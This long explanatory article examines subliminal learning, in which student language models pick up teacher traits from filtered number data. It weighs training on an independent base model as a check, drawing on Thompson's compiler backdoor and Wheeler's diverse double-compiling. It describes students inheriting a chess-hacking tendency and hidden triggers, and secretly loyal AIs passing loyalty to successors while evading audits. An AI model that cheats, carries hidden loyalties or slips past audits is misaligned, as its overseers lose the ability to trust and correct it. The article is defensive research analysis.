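# Training a Successor from an Independent Base Model as a Check on Inherited Traits

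## What can a model inherit from the model that wrote its training data?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). People used to write the text that such models learn from, but older models now write some of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that older models also filter pretraining text, label which answers are preferable and judge other models' output.

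In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait of the model that wrote its training data even when the data is unrelated to the trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. A possible safeguard is to build the new model, or a copy of it made for comparison, on a network that shares no weights with the old one.

### Base models and distillation

Developers begin by filling a network with random weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. These starting values are called the initialization, and a new random draw gives a different one. Pretraining then runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. If the text reads "owls hunt at night", the adjustment makes "night" slightly more likely after "owls hunt at". The result is a base model, which continues text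 fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand questions with helpful answers. Much of the research on subliminal learning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on, which is smaller when the rank is lower.

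Two models share a base when their weights descend from the same pretraining run. The experiments often start from a chat model that has already had some fine-tuning, but teacher and student still begin with identical weights. An independent base model comes from its own pretraining run, with its own initialization, and shares no weights with the model it is compared to. Its training data may still overlap with that model's, even completely. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses the PolyPythia models, which include small networks with the same design that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

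Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In hard-label distillation, the student trains only on the text the teacher wrote. If the teacher completed "my favourite bird is the" with "owl", the student learns to write "owl" there. Soft-label distillation gives the student the teacher's probabilities for the next token, say 60% for "owl", 20% for "robin" and the rest spread across other tokens, which provides much more information per word. Distillation is called on-policy when the student writes the text. The student might write "my favourite bird is the robin", and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each position. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, soft labels transferred traits more consistently and with less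 training than hard labels.

### Owls in the numbers

The basic subliminal-learning experiment needs only hard labels. Researchers create the teacher by giving a chat model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls." "Love" here means how often the model answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested four animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On average, the model chose the target animal 5% of the time under its default prompt and 98% of the time under a prompt that named the animal.

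The researchers then ask the teacher for number sequences, which are the carrier data. In a typical request, from Feng and colleagues, the teacher must continue the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with up to ten more values of at most three digits. Its reply begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, so no reply can mention an owl or anything else in words. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, kept 10,000 examples for each data set.

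The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never receives the owl prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the number requests and the teacher's replies, then ask it about animals. Nief and colleagues asked 50 differently worded questions and collected 100 answers to each. Direct questions can miss the effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen", the model's name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's favourite animal in a short story or an answer to an everyday question.

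Fine-tuning on thousands of number lists can shift a model's answers regardless of the teacher's preferences, so a higher score for owls proves little by itself. Experiments therefore include a control student, trained in the same way on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt. Tang and colleagues count as transfer only what the student shows beyond its matched control. This comparison was useful because long training on numbers damaged the general language ability of their students and controls about equally, but only the students of biased teachers took on the bias.

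The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. It named the cat 87% of the time when they trained the smallest possible LoRA add-on, but 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. It seems not to be a by-product of LoRA, since Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without it, and so did Feng's group when they added data. The claim that the effect is fragile is harder to dismiss. Nief's group saw no effect in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used 30,000 number lists per animal and brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to almost 100% for the target animal.

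Work by Hu and colleagues may help explain such disagreements. They recovered a written prompt naming the teacher's animal from number data that had not passed the trait to the student, so the data did contain the information. They then changed how they trained the student and produced transfer in models that had shown none. A student may therefore fail to pick up a trait only because of how it was trained, which is a problem for any safety check that relies on a trait not appearing.

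Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether a teacher can pass on traits more consequential than harmless animal preferences to a student that shares its base model. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in phrases, collected its answers to unrelated instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the rest rose from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at letter counting, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, which learned from the teacher's probabilities over number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game. After training on that teacher's number sequences, students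 tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.

A student model can inherit a skill from its teacher, at least in part, and it can also inherit a conditional rule or a tendency to cheat. In these experiments, no student fully matched its teacher.

### Thompson's compiler

Security researchers have had a similar worry for four decades. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary that the machine runs. The compiler is also a program, and each new version is normally compiled by an existing one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a dishonest programmer could exploit this. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a password known to him whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration, which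 recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations back during compilation. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. Every compiler then built from the clean source with that binary still contained both alterations. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the original code from Thompson, which was 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it. The altered compiler never spread beyond one other Unix group, which grew suspicious because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself.

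The owl experiment resembles Thompson's altered compiler, with training data in place of source code and weights in place of the binary. People can read and filter the number lists and find nothing wrong, yet training on them still changes the student. But Thompson's alteration was designed to copy itself in full, while a subliminal trait passes on without anyone intending it and arrives weakened. A trait that weakened in every generation might die out unless something in the chain sustained it.

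### Successors with a hidden allegiance

Several writers have applied Thompson's lesson to AI. The essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* applies it to the weights of a single model, where an attacker with write access could plant a backdoor that nobody knows how to find by reading the weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends it to coding agents that rewrite their own instructions after each round of tests, and shows that a poisoned test can lead such an agent to adopt unsafe habits.

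The case most relevant to successors is secret loyalty. A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosure to the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a scale with political bias at the mild end, because ordinary tests catch it fairly easily. Backdoors, which produce bad behaviour only on a trigger, are worse. The worst case is a secretly loyal model that needs no trigger and works out for itself how to serve its principal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents simple examples of secretly loyal models, trained to favour a particular politician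 under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise.

Once an AI system can train its successors by itself, a secretly loyal one can pass its loyalty on indefinitely with no further effort from the attacker, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, which builds on work by Tom Davidson, adds that an attacker almost has to rely on this, because the model they compromise today will probably not be the one in use when the stakes are highest. The same essay says the loyalty could pass through the successor's training data, decisions about its design, direct changes to its weights, and the instructions and reward processes that shape its behaviour.

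Subliminal learning would make traits passed on through training data especially hard to detect. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that distillation underpins the transfer of capabilities from one generation of models to the next. They give the example of a politically biased model whose code or mathematical reasoning is used as training data. The bias could pass to the new model even if the code never mentions politics.

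Proponents of this argument acknowledge a gap in it. A taste for owls, or even a habit of cheating at chess, is very different from a standing plan to serve a hidden master and pass that plan on. Dubiński and colleagues used skills and backdoors as stand-ins because real loyalties are hard to elicit and measure. Whether innocent-looking data could transmit a strategic loyalty is an open question. But the person training the successor would not know which trait to look for, and most defences against subliminal learning require that knowledge, as Egan and colleagues point out.

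### A second base, as replacement or as comparison

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of one network's weights, so only a student that shares this accident can pick up the signal. If they are right, a student trained from a base model with different weights would learn to continue number sequences but nothing about owls.

The proposal comes in two forms. In the first, the developer builds the successor on an independent base and trains it on the older model's text. This option is more thorough but more expensive, because the developer must pay for a new pretraining run or adopt somebody else's base, and must give up any benefits of the old weights. In the second, the developer keeps the successor on the old base and trains a second student on an independent base with the same data. The second student is used only for comparison, so it doesn't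 have to be good enough to release. Any behaviour that appears in the successor but not in the second student then needs an explanation.

Compilers offer a precedent for using an independent base as a comparison rather than a replacement. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler detects rigged compilers by rebuilding them through a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. He argues that using the second compiler for everything would only move the blind trust from one program to another, whereas an attacker who wants to survive a comparison must corrupt both. A developer who moves the successor to a new base likewise takes on whatever is wrong with that base. It would make sense to borrow the comparison base from a different company, since, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues, a single principal is unlikely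 to have compromised every laboratory. The comparison can reveal only behaviour that somebody manages to draw out of the successor, so it would miss a loyalty that does not show during the tests.

Neither form blocks the other routes listed above. A loyal system that can edit the successor's weights or its reward process doesn't need to pass on its loyalty through number sequences. For the route through the data, the proposal's value depends on whether a new base blocks the trait and whether that base is really independent. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. That result covers only one kind of trait in one kind of data. The new base may also not be independent if it learned from much the same text as the old one, some of it perhaps written by the model under suspicion.

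## How does diverse double-compiling expose a rigged compiler?

Thompson's attack puts hidden code in a compiler's binary while leaving the source code clean, so a defender has to find out whether the binary matches the source. A modern compiler's binary has millions of bytes, too many for anyone to read. Recompiling the source with the suspect compiler puts the hidden code back. A compiler from another supplier would leave it out, but two honest compilers translate the same source into different machine code, so a difference between their outputs doesn't prove tampering. No general method can decide whether two different binaries behave identically. If one existed, a programmer could write two programs that apply the method to themselves, then behave differently if the result is "equivalent" and identically if it is "not equivalent", so the result would be wrong either way.

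Henry Spencer briefly suggested a way around this in a 1998 online post. Wheeler developed the idea in detail, named it diverse double-compiling (DDC), and tested it on real compilers. The defender uses the second compiler to rebuild the tool that made the suspect binary, then uses the rebuilt tool to make the binary again.

### Compiling twice

Suppose a supplier releases version 8 of a C compiler and says it compiled version 8 with version 7. In Wheeler's notation, version 8 is the compiler under test, with binary cA and source sA. Version 7 is the parent, with binary cP and source sP. The defender also has an unrelated compiler, cT. The expression c(s, x) stands for the binary that compiler x produces from source s, so the supplier is claiming that cA = c(sA, cP).

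The defender then takes three steps:

1. Compile the source of version 7 with the unrelated compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
2. Compile the source of version 8 with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If the two are identical, the binary of version 8 matches its source, provided that certain assumptions hold.

The test compares the outputs of two copies of version 7, one from the supplier and one that the defender made with cT. The two copies will almost certainly differ as files, but they should do the same thing when run, because both are translations of sP. People often object that different compilers don't produce identical output. That is true, but the test never compares the output of cT with the output of the supplier's compiler. Wheeler complains that this misunderstanding is especially hard to correct.

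The reason is easier to see with a simpler program, such as a few lines of C that calculate 2 + 2 and print the result. Two compilers will turn those lines into two different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. Two unrigged binaries of version 7 must therefore produce the same file when they compile the source of version 8. This holds even if cT produces code for a different kind of processor. Stage1 then runs on a different machine from the supplier's version 7, but it can still produce version 8 for the original machine.

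This is also why the defender has to compile twice. After the first compilation, the result's machine instructions still reflect cT's rules for generating them. In the second, the rules in sP determine the instructions, as they did when the supplier made cA.

Suppose the supplier's copy of version 7 contains Thompson's alterations and passed them to version 8. The defender made stage1 from clean source with a compiler that lacks those alterations, so stage1 has no hidden code to pass on. Stage2 is therefore clean and does not match cA, which exposes the attack.

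Many compilers compile themselves. In that case sP and sA are the same, and the defender compiles one source twice. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first presented in 2005) covered only this case. Wheeler's later version of the method allows any parent, so it can also handle compilers that build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

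Before the main test, the defender should repeat the supplier's own process and check whether it produces cA again. Wheeler compares this regeneration check to the control in an experiment. If it fails, the defender lacks some detail of how the supplier built cA, perhaps a compiler setting or a library version, and a mismatch in the main test couldn't be interpreted. Passing is not evidence of honesty, since a rigged compiler can also reproduce itself. In practice the check often fails. Wheeler tried many times to reproduce the copy of GCC, a widely used free compiler, that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but could not because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built the binary.

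### What "trusted" means

DDC requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, at least when it compiles sA, meaning that the same input must always give the same output. Some compilers produce output that depends on random numbers, memory addresses, or which parallel task finishes first. Others write the time of compilation into the file. Defenders can usually deal with this by fixing the random seed or by comparing files from a stage before the compiler adds the time.

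The parent's source must also not rely on behavior that its programming language doesn't specify. Consider a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the answer. If the user types 5, the program prints 6 whichever correct compiler built it. If the user types 2,147,483,648, the output may depend on the compiler, because the C standard guarantees only a much smaller range for ordinary integers. A parent compiler that relied on such a number could fail the test even if no one had attacked it.

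The second compiler, cT, doesn't have to be deterministic or support the whole language sP is written in, but it must support every feature sP uses. If sP relies on unofficial extensions to the language, the defender can add them to an existing compiler or rewrite those parts of the source as equivalent code that doesn't use them.

The comparison must also be trustworthy. A corrupted operating system might return a clean file for inspection but run a different one. The defender can avoid this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer.

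The remaining assumption is that cT has no hidden code that would change how it compiles sP. Wheeler calls the condition that sets off hidden code a "trigger" and what the code then does a "payload". Even a malicious compiler can meet this requirement, such as one that inserts a password into every login program but compiles sP correctly. cT may also have ordinary bugs, as long as none of them affects sP. The computer that runs the test has to meet the same standard, so Wheeler recommends one that is cut off from networks and runs nothing else.

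Defenders can rarely prove that cT meets this requirement, but they can choose a compiler that is very unlikely to violate it. They can use an old compiler, whose developers would have had trouble planting a trigger for a program that did not yet exist, or write a small one themselves and keep it secret. Ideally, cT shares no ancestral code with the suspect compiler, and no version of the suspect compiler ever compiled cT, including cT's earliest versions. Otherwise, the suspect compiler might have inserted code into cT that recognises the suspect compiler's source.

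The defender also has the advantage of choosing cT after the attack has taken place. To evade DDC, attackers must therefore corrupt every compiler that a defender might pick, and each corrupted compiler must recognise the others. The hidden changes must also have the same effect on the compiler under test. If cT inserts one backdoor and the supplier's compiler inserts another, stage2 and cA still differ.

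Wheeler gives two reasons for using the trusted compiler, cT, only as a check and not for everything. The first is practical. cT may be slow, expensive or designed for the wrong processor, or it may lack functions that most users need. Those weaknesses hardly matter in a test where it has to compile one program, and a small, simple compiler is easier to verify than a full-featured one. The second is that general use would only move the blind trust to cT, whereas defenders who keep it as a check can repeat DDC with further compilers.

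### What a pass proves

Wheeler proved three results about DDC in formal logic. He used an automated theorem prover to find the proofs and a separate program to check every step.

The main result is that if stage2 and cA are identical, then cA corresponds exactly to sA, meaning that the binary does what its source specifies and nothing more. By assumption, cT translates sP accurately, so stage1 is a faithful version of the parent. Also by assumption, the compiler that sP describes translates sA accurately, so stage2 corresponds exactly to sA. If cA is bit-for-bit identical to stage2, it must correspond to sA as well. This holds regardless of how the supplier actually made cA or whether the parent is deterministic.

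The next result, that honest compilers pass, depends on determinism. If the supplier's copy of version 7 matches its source, the supplier really used that copy to make version 8, and the source of version 7 is deterministic and portable in the ways described above, then stage2 and cA must be identical. Without this result, DDC might be sound but fail every compiler. Together, the two results mean that uncontrolled randomness can cause a false alarm but cannot give a rigged compiler a valid pass. The third result is that the supplier's copy of version 7 matches its source, as the second result requires, if a grandparent compiler translated sP accurately.

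A failure is harder to interpret than a pass because it shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. For example, the supplier might have compiled version 8 with another honest compiler, or added a few unused bytes to the end of the file. Either would make the comparison fail even though nobody had hidden anything.

A compiler can pass DDC even if its source is malicious. If sA contains code that spies on users, a binary that matches sA will spy on them too. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people found an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 quietly inserting calls that report usage data into the programs it compiled. DDC would not typically detect behaviour of that kind. Somebody still has to review the source, but programmers do that routinely, whereas hardly anyone can review a large binary.

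The reviewer must also read the parent's source. Suppose an attacker adds self-copying malicious code to the source of version 7 and deletes it from the source of version 8. A reviewer who read only version 8's source would see nothing wrong. But when the defender compiles sP, version 7's source, with cT, the resulting stage1 would contain the malicious code. Stage1 would pass it on to stage2, which could match the supplier's corrupted version 8 exactly. The formal proof doesn't cover this case, because sP no longer describes an accurate compiler. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and advises running DDC on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next one.

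### Trying it on real compilers

Wheeler demonstrated DDC with four compilers: a small C compiler, a widely used C compiler, and two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted.

The small C compiler was tcc, with GCC as cT. At first the result didn't match, although nobody had tampered with anything. He eventually found two faults in tcc. One was a mistake in converting 8-bit numbers, which made tcc use six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would have worked. The other was that tcc stored certain numbers in twelve bytes but set only ten of them, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. Once he had worked round both faults, the files were identical. GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain, so this demonstration shows that DDC can reproduce an untampered compiler but is little evidence of the value of using an independent compiler as cT.

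The Lisp demonstration included a real attack. Wheeler took an honest compiler and a corrupted one that Wolfgang Goerigk had written for earlier research, and adapted them to run on ordinary Lisp systems. The corrupted compiler compiled a factorial program correctly and could reproduce itself from the clean source, so neither an ordinary test nor the regeneration check detected it. When it received one particular login program, it substituted a different one. Wheeler ran DDC on the clean source with an unrelated Lisp system as cT. The result matched the honest compiler's binary but not the corrupted one, which was about 270 lines longer. The extra lines included a copy of the login program for the compiler to recognise, which an honest compiler would not need.

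Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked on a large compiler. He chose version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler, which he used as cT, could not easily compile the newer versions he tried. Again the first results did not match. GCC's binary contained the name of the directory in which he had built it, so that name had to be the same both times. A harder problem was that GCC's build scripts, contrary to the documentation, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished binary contained code from two compilers. After he changed the build process, every file matched, including the main C compiler of about 6.2 million bytes.

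This result shows that DDC works on a large industrial compiler. It doesn't show whether any copy of GCC in use was rigged, because Wheeler built the copy he tested. He also left out the operating system and the assembler and linker, which turn GCC's output into a finished binary. A defender could include them by treating them as parts of the compiler, but this would take more work.

Others have since used DDC. In a 2018 thesis at the University of Oslo, Skrimstad built a self-copying attack on the compiler for Google's Go language and detected it by running DDC with several other compilers. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, applied DDC to their own binary. They compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical binary each time. Wheeler welcomed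 this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three GCC versions are versions of the same compiler and the distributions share many components, so one old corruption could have affected several of the checks.

### When independent programs fail together

An experiment from 1986 seems to undermine any method that relies on independent programs. Engineers had proposed to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is accepted. This method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by taking programs that different people had written to the same specification and running them on a million test inputs, which they considered equivalent to about twenty years of use. When one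 program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than they would have been if the failures were independent. One plausible reason is that some parts of a specification are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

Wheeler argues that agreement between separately written compilers is still useful evidence even if they share mistakes, because DDC looks for deliberate alterations. An alteration like Thompson's takes skilled work and makes large changes to the binary, so anyone is unlikely to write it by accident, let alone twice in the same form. DDC also uses only one pair of inputs, sP and sA, whereas N-version programming needs the programs to be right on every input they might receive.

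Wheeler concedes that if the supplier's compiler and cT both mistranslate the source in the same way, DDC will report a match and miss the error. Knight and Leveson's result implies that this is somewhat more likely than it would be if compilers' errors were independent. Wheeler still expects it to be rare in mature compilers, which go through large test suites and usually have to compile themselves, and he points out that DDC did reveal the number-conversion bug in tcc. He also designed DDC to detect deliberate, self-copying attacks, not to prove that a compiler is correct. His reply is convincing for faults too intricate to arise twice by chance, such as Thompson's alteration, but a trait that two language models share need not be that intricate.

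## Why was hidden trait transfer thought to need a shared base model?

Diverse double-compiling can expose Thompson's alteration because the alteration cannot get into a compiler with a separate history. The hope that a separate base model would protect a successor in the same way came from Cloud and colleagues' 2025 work on subliminal learning. That work reported two cases in which traits failed to transfer, and a theorem that seemed to explain why.

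VentureBeat reported that a trait did not pass from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models have different starting weights and tokenizers (the rules for splitting text into tokens), and probably different architectures and pretraining data. The result doesn't show which difference stopped the trait. Traits were also hard to pass to Qwen2.5 in general. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments on open models found transfer for only the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. If Qwen2.5 did not learn to favour owls from a teacher with the same base model, its failure to learn this from a teacher with a different one is weaker evidence that transfer needs a shared base model.

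The other failure came from a much smaller network, in which Cloud's group could vary the starting weights and nothing else. The network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had ten outputs, one for each digit, and a few auxiliary outputs that had no assigned meaning. The researchers trained the teacher's digit outputs on labelled images. This also changed its auxiliary outputs, because they depended on the same hidden layers. The student then learned to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, without ever receiving a digit or a label. It still learned to classify digits much more accurately than chance (about 10%), but only if it started from the same random weights as the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their student reached 75.16% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights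 and 9.52% with its own.

Alex Cloud drew a practical lesson from these results in 2025, telling VentureBeat that developers could "use models from different families, or different base models within the same family". He thought that using one base for the teacher and another for the student "might be sufficient", which would be cheaper than generating data with several models. A developer who generates fine-tuning data with a version of the student's own base should ask whether that version has properties the student shouldn't acquire, and use a different model if it does. The theorem supports even Cloud's tentative claim about two bases less than it first appears to.

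### The first training step

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem. If teacher and student share an initialization, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, in exceptional cases, neither towards nor away from them. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reduces the theorem's core to a few lines of algebra that apply to both ordinary and quantum networks.

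The teacher and student start from the same weights, θ0. Extra training changes the teacher's weights by Δ, to θ0 + Δ. The Jacobian J, measured at θ0, gives the rate at which each carrier output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's carrier outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

The student trains to shrink half the squared difference between its carrier outputs and the teacher's. Gradient descent changes the weights in whichever direction reduces this error fastest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. From θ0, the first step is

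ηJᵀJΔ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step goes the way the teacher went, take its inner product with Δ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A positive total means that they point in broadly the same direction. Here the total is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

This is a learning rate times a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only when JΔ = 0, that is, when the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the carrier outputs. The algebra doesn't depend on what the carrier data is about, so filtering the data by meaning doesn't remove the guarantee.

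Suppose a network has two weights and one carrier output, and its liking for owls is the value of its first weight. With J = (1, 2), raising the first weight by 1 raises the carrier output by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 2. The teacher has Δ = (1, 0), so its liking for owls and its carrier output are each 1 higher than before. At a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first step is 0.1 × 1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). The student's liking for owls rises by 0.1, although it trained only on the carrier output.

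The student's second weight also moves, even though the teacher's never did, because a change in either weight could have raised the carrier output. Each step halves the remaining gap. The student ends up at (0.2, 0.4), where its carrier output matches the teacher's exactly. Its liking for owls is one fifth as strong as the teacher's, which shows one way a trait can weaken in transfer.

Even when models share a base, the guarantee covers only Δ as a whole, so a particular trait can fail to transfer if the teacher also changed in other ways. If a teacher moves by (1, −1), for example, its carrier output falls by 1. A student with the same starting weights then steps by (−0.1, −0.2), which lowers its liking for owls even though the step's inner product with Δ is still positive.

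The theorem also covers only the first step. In experiments by Zhang and Chen, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, up to a limit. Beyond that, they learned less because the rates in J no longer held. The theorem doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect either. Zhang and Chen corrupted a teacher so that it confused pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small, fully connected network, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. In small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, because the corruption barely changed the teacher's outputs for digits.

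### A student with different weights

If the student has its own base, it also has its own Jacobian, J′. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that its first weight is again its liking for owls and that its carrier output has the same gap of 1 to close. The first step becomes ηJ′ᵀJΔ. Because the two Jacobians differ, the inner product is no longer a sum of squares and can take either sign.

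If J′ = (−1, 2), the step is (−0.1, 0.2), and the student's liking for owls falls. If J′ = (0, 2), the step is (0, 0.2), and that liking doesn't change. But if J′ = (3, 1), the step is (0.3, 0.1), which closes the whole gap at once and raises the student's liking for owls by 0.3, more than the 0.2 that the student with the teacher's own base ever reaches.

Real models with different bases give different outputs even before any trait is added. A control student is also trained to close that difference, so subtracting the control's first step leaves ηJ′ᵀJΔ, as in the simplified case.

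Transfer depends on whether the two networks link the trait to the carrier outputs in similar ways. The teacher's new trait shifts the teacher's carrier outputs in some pattern. If the same trait would shift the student's outputs in a similar pattern, training the student to copy the pattern pushes it towards the trait. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a model that loves cats, which might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Two models that learned this saying from separate bodies of English text could both have this link without sharing any weights.

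The theorem shows that a shared initialization is sufficient for a first step towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues note that the theorem and the failed transfers together suggested it was necessary, but their own experiments with separately initialized models contradict this.

Brockers and colleagues tested whether the student digit classifier had to share the teacher's starting weights by giving it new random weights one part at a time. New weights in both hidden layers made transfer less efficient, but it recovered when the network had enough auxiliary outputs. Transfer also still occurred when they added or removed a hidden layer, or replaced the student with a convolutional network of similar size. But a new random layer for the auxiliary outputs severely weakened transfer, and a new random layer for the digit outputs kept accuracy at chance, however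 many auxiliary outputs there were.

The last of these results suggests that the original digit experiment was an unusually harsh test of whether traits can transfer between independent models. Training never updates the weights of the student's digit outputs, so they keep their random starting values. If those values differ from the teacher's, the student may form an excellent internal representation of digits and still not output the right ones. Pretrained language models differ because each has already learned to connect its internal representation of owls to the word "owl". Failed transfer between two untrained classifiers is therefore weak evidence that transfer would fail between two pretrained language models.

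Brockers and colleagues expect a similar condition in language models, where the layer that turns internal activity into token probabilities would serve as both sets of outputs. Models from the same family often arrange tokens similarly relative to one another. If that similarity is enough to meet the condition, having different hidden layers would not protect such models. The researchers leave open what happens between families with different tokenizers.

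### What the explanations predict for a new base

Much of the research in 2026 tried to explain how a student model picks up a preference from number lists. The explanations differ on how much this depends on the peculiarities of one network, so they lead to different predictions for a student with a different base model.

Hadley and Gultepe attribute the most to the shared initialization. They treat the teacher as, in effect, a random network that turns each system prompt into a slightly different distribution of numbers. If so, prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar numbers, and shuffling the numbers should destroy the signal, as Cloud's group had found. To test the idea, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the trait passed through connections learned from text, the noise should have disrupted the transfer.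 Instead, the change in animal preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They conclude that teacher and student must share an initialization, which implies that a new base model would block the trait.

The experiment is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait between models that share it. The conclusion that transfer needs a shared base model also depends on the relevant structure not arising naturally in networks that train on similar data. Hadley and Gultepe state this condition, but their noise experiment doesn't test it, because the student always had the teacher's noise. They also accept that noise may not be the only carrier.

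Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text, to shift its behaviour. They measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations. Students trained on numbers the teacher generated still acquired the preference when this vector replaced the prompt, but transfer almost disappeared when the prompt was kept and the vector removed. The training also gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's. Of the 16 animals they tried, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that did not change the untrained model's answers, and students acquired none of those four preferences.

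This account also covers teachers whose preference for owls comes from a system prompt. Such a teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem does not strictly apply. But if the prompt acts like a fixed vector, its effect is much like that of a small change in the weights.

According to Blank and colleagues, a cat vector has effects related to cats, which other models could detect, and side effects peculiar to one model. Filtering the data removes the first kind and leaves the second, so a student with a different base model would find nothing in the numbers to connect with cats. They tested this with Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using four animal traits and six emotions. Steering a model with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting text it had generated under that trait. Steering OLMo-3 made it worse at predicting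 Qwen's number lists. These results fit the explanation, but they are averages over ten traits in one pair of models, and the researchers did not train any student on numbers from another model family. Two models might share side effects for some traits, and a filter might leave some meaning in the data.

It is unclear whether prompted teachers pass on steering vectors at all. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers imitated the vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Hadley and Gultepe may have been looking for something different from what Blank's group looked for. They compared the student with a vector they had extracted from requests for information about each animal, while Blank's group used the shift caused by the teacher's own prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a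 steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

Li and colleagues use kernels, which measure how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. They trace the influence in two stages. First, learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which changes its auxiliary outputs on noise. Then the student trains to match those outputs, which changes its own hidden layers and therefore its digit outputs. When the teacher and student share starting weights, the second stage mirrors the first, so the combined effect cannot point away from what the teacher learned, at least in the simplest case of one training step each.

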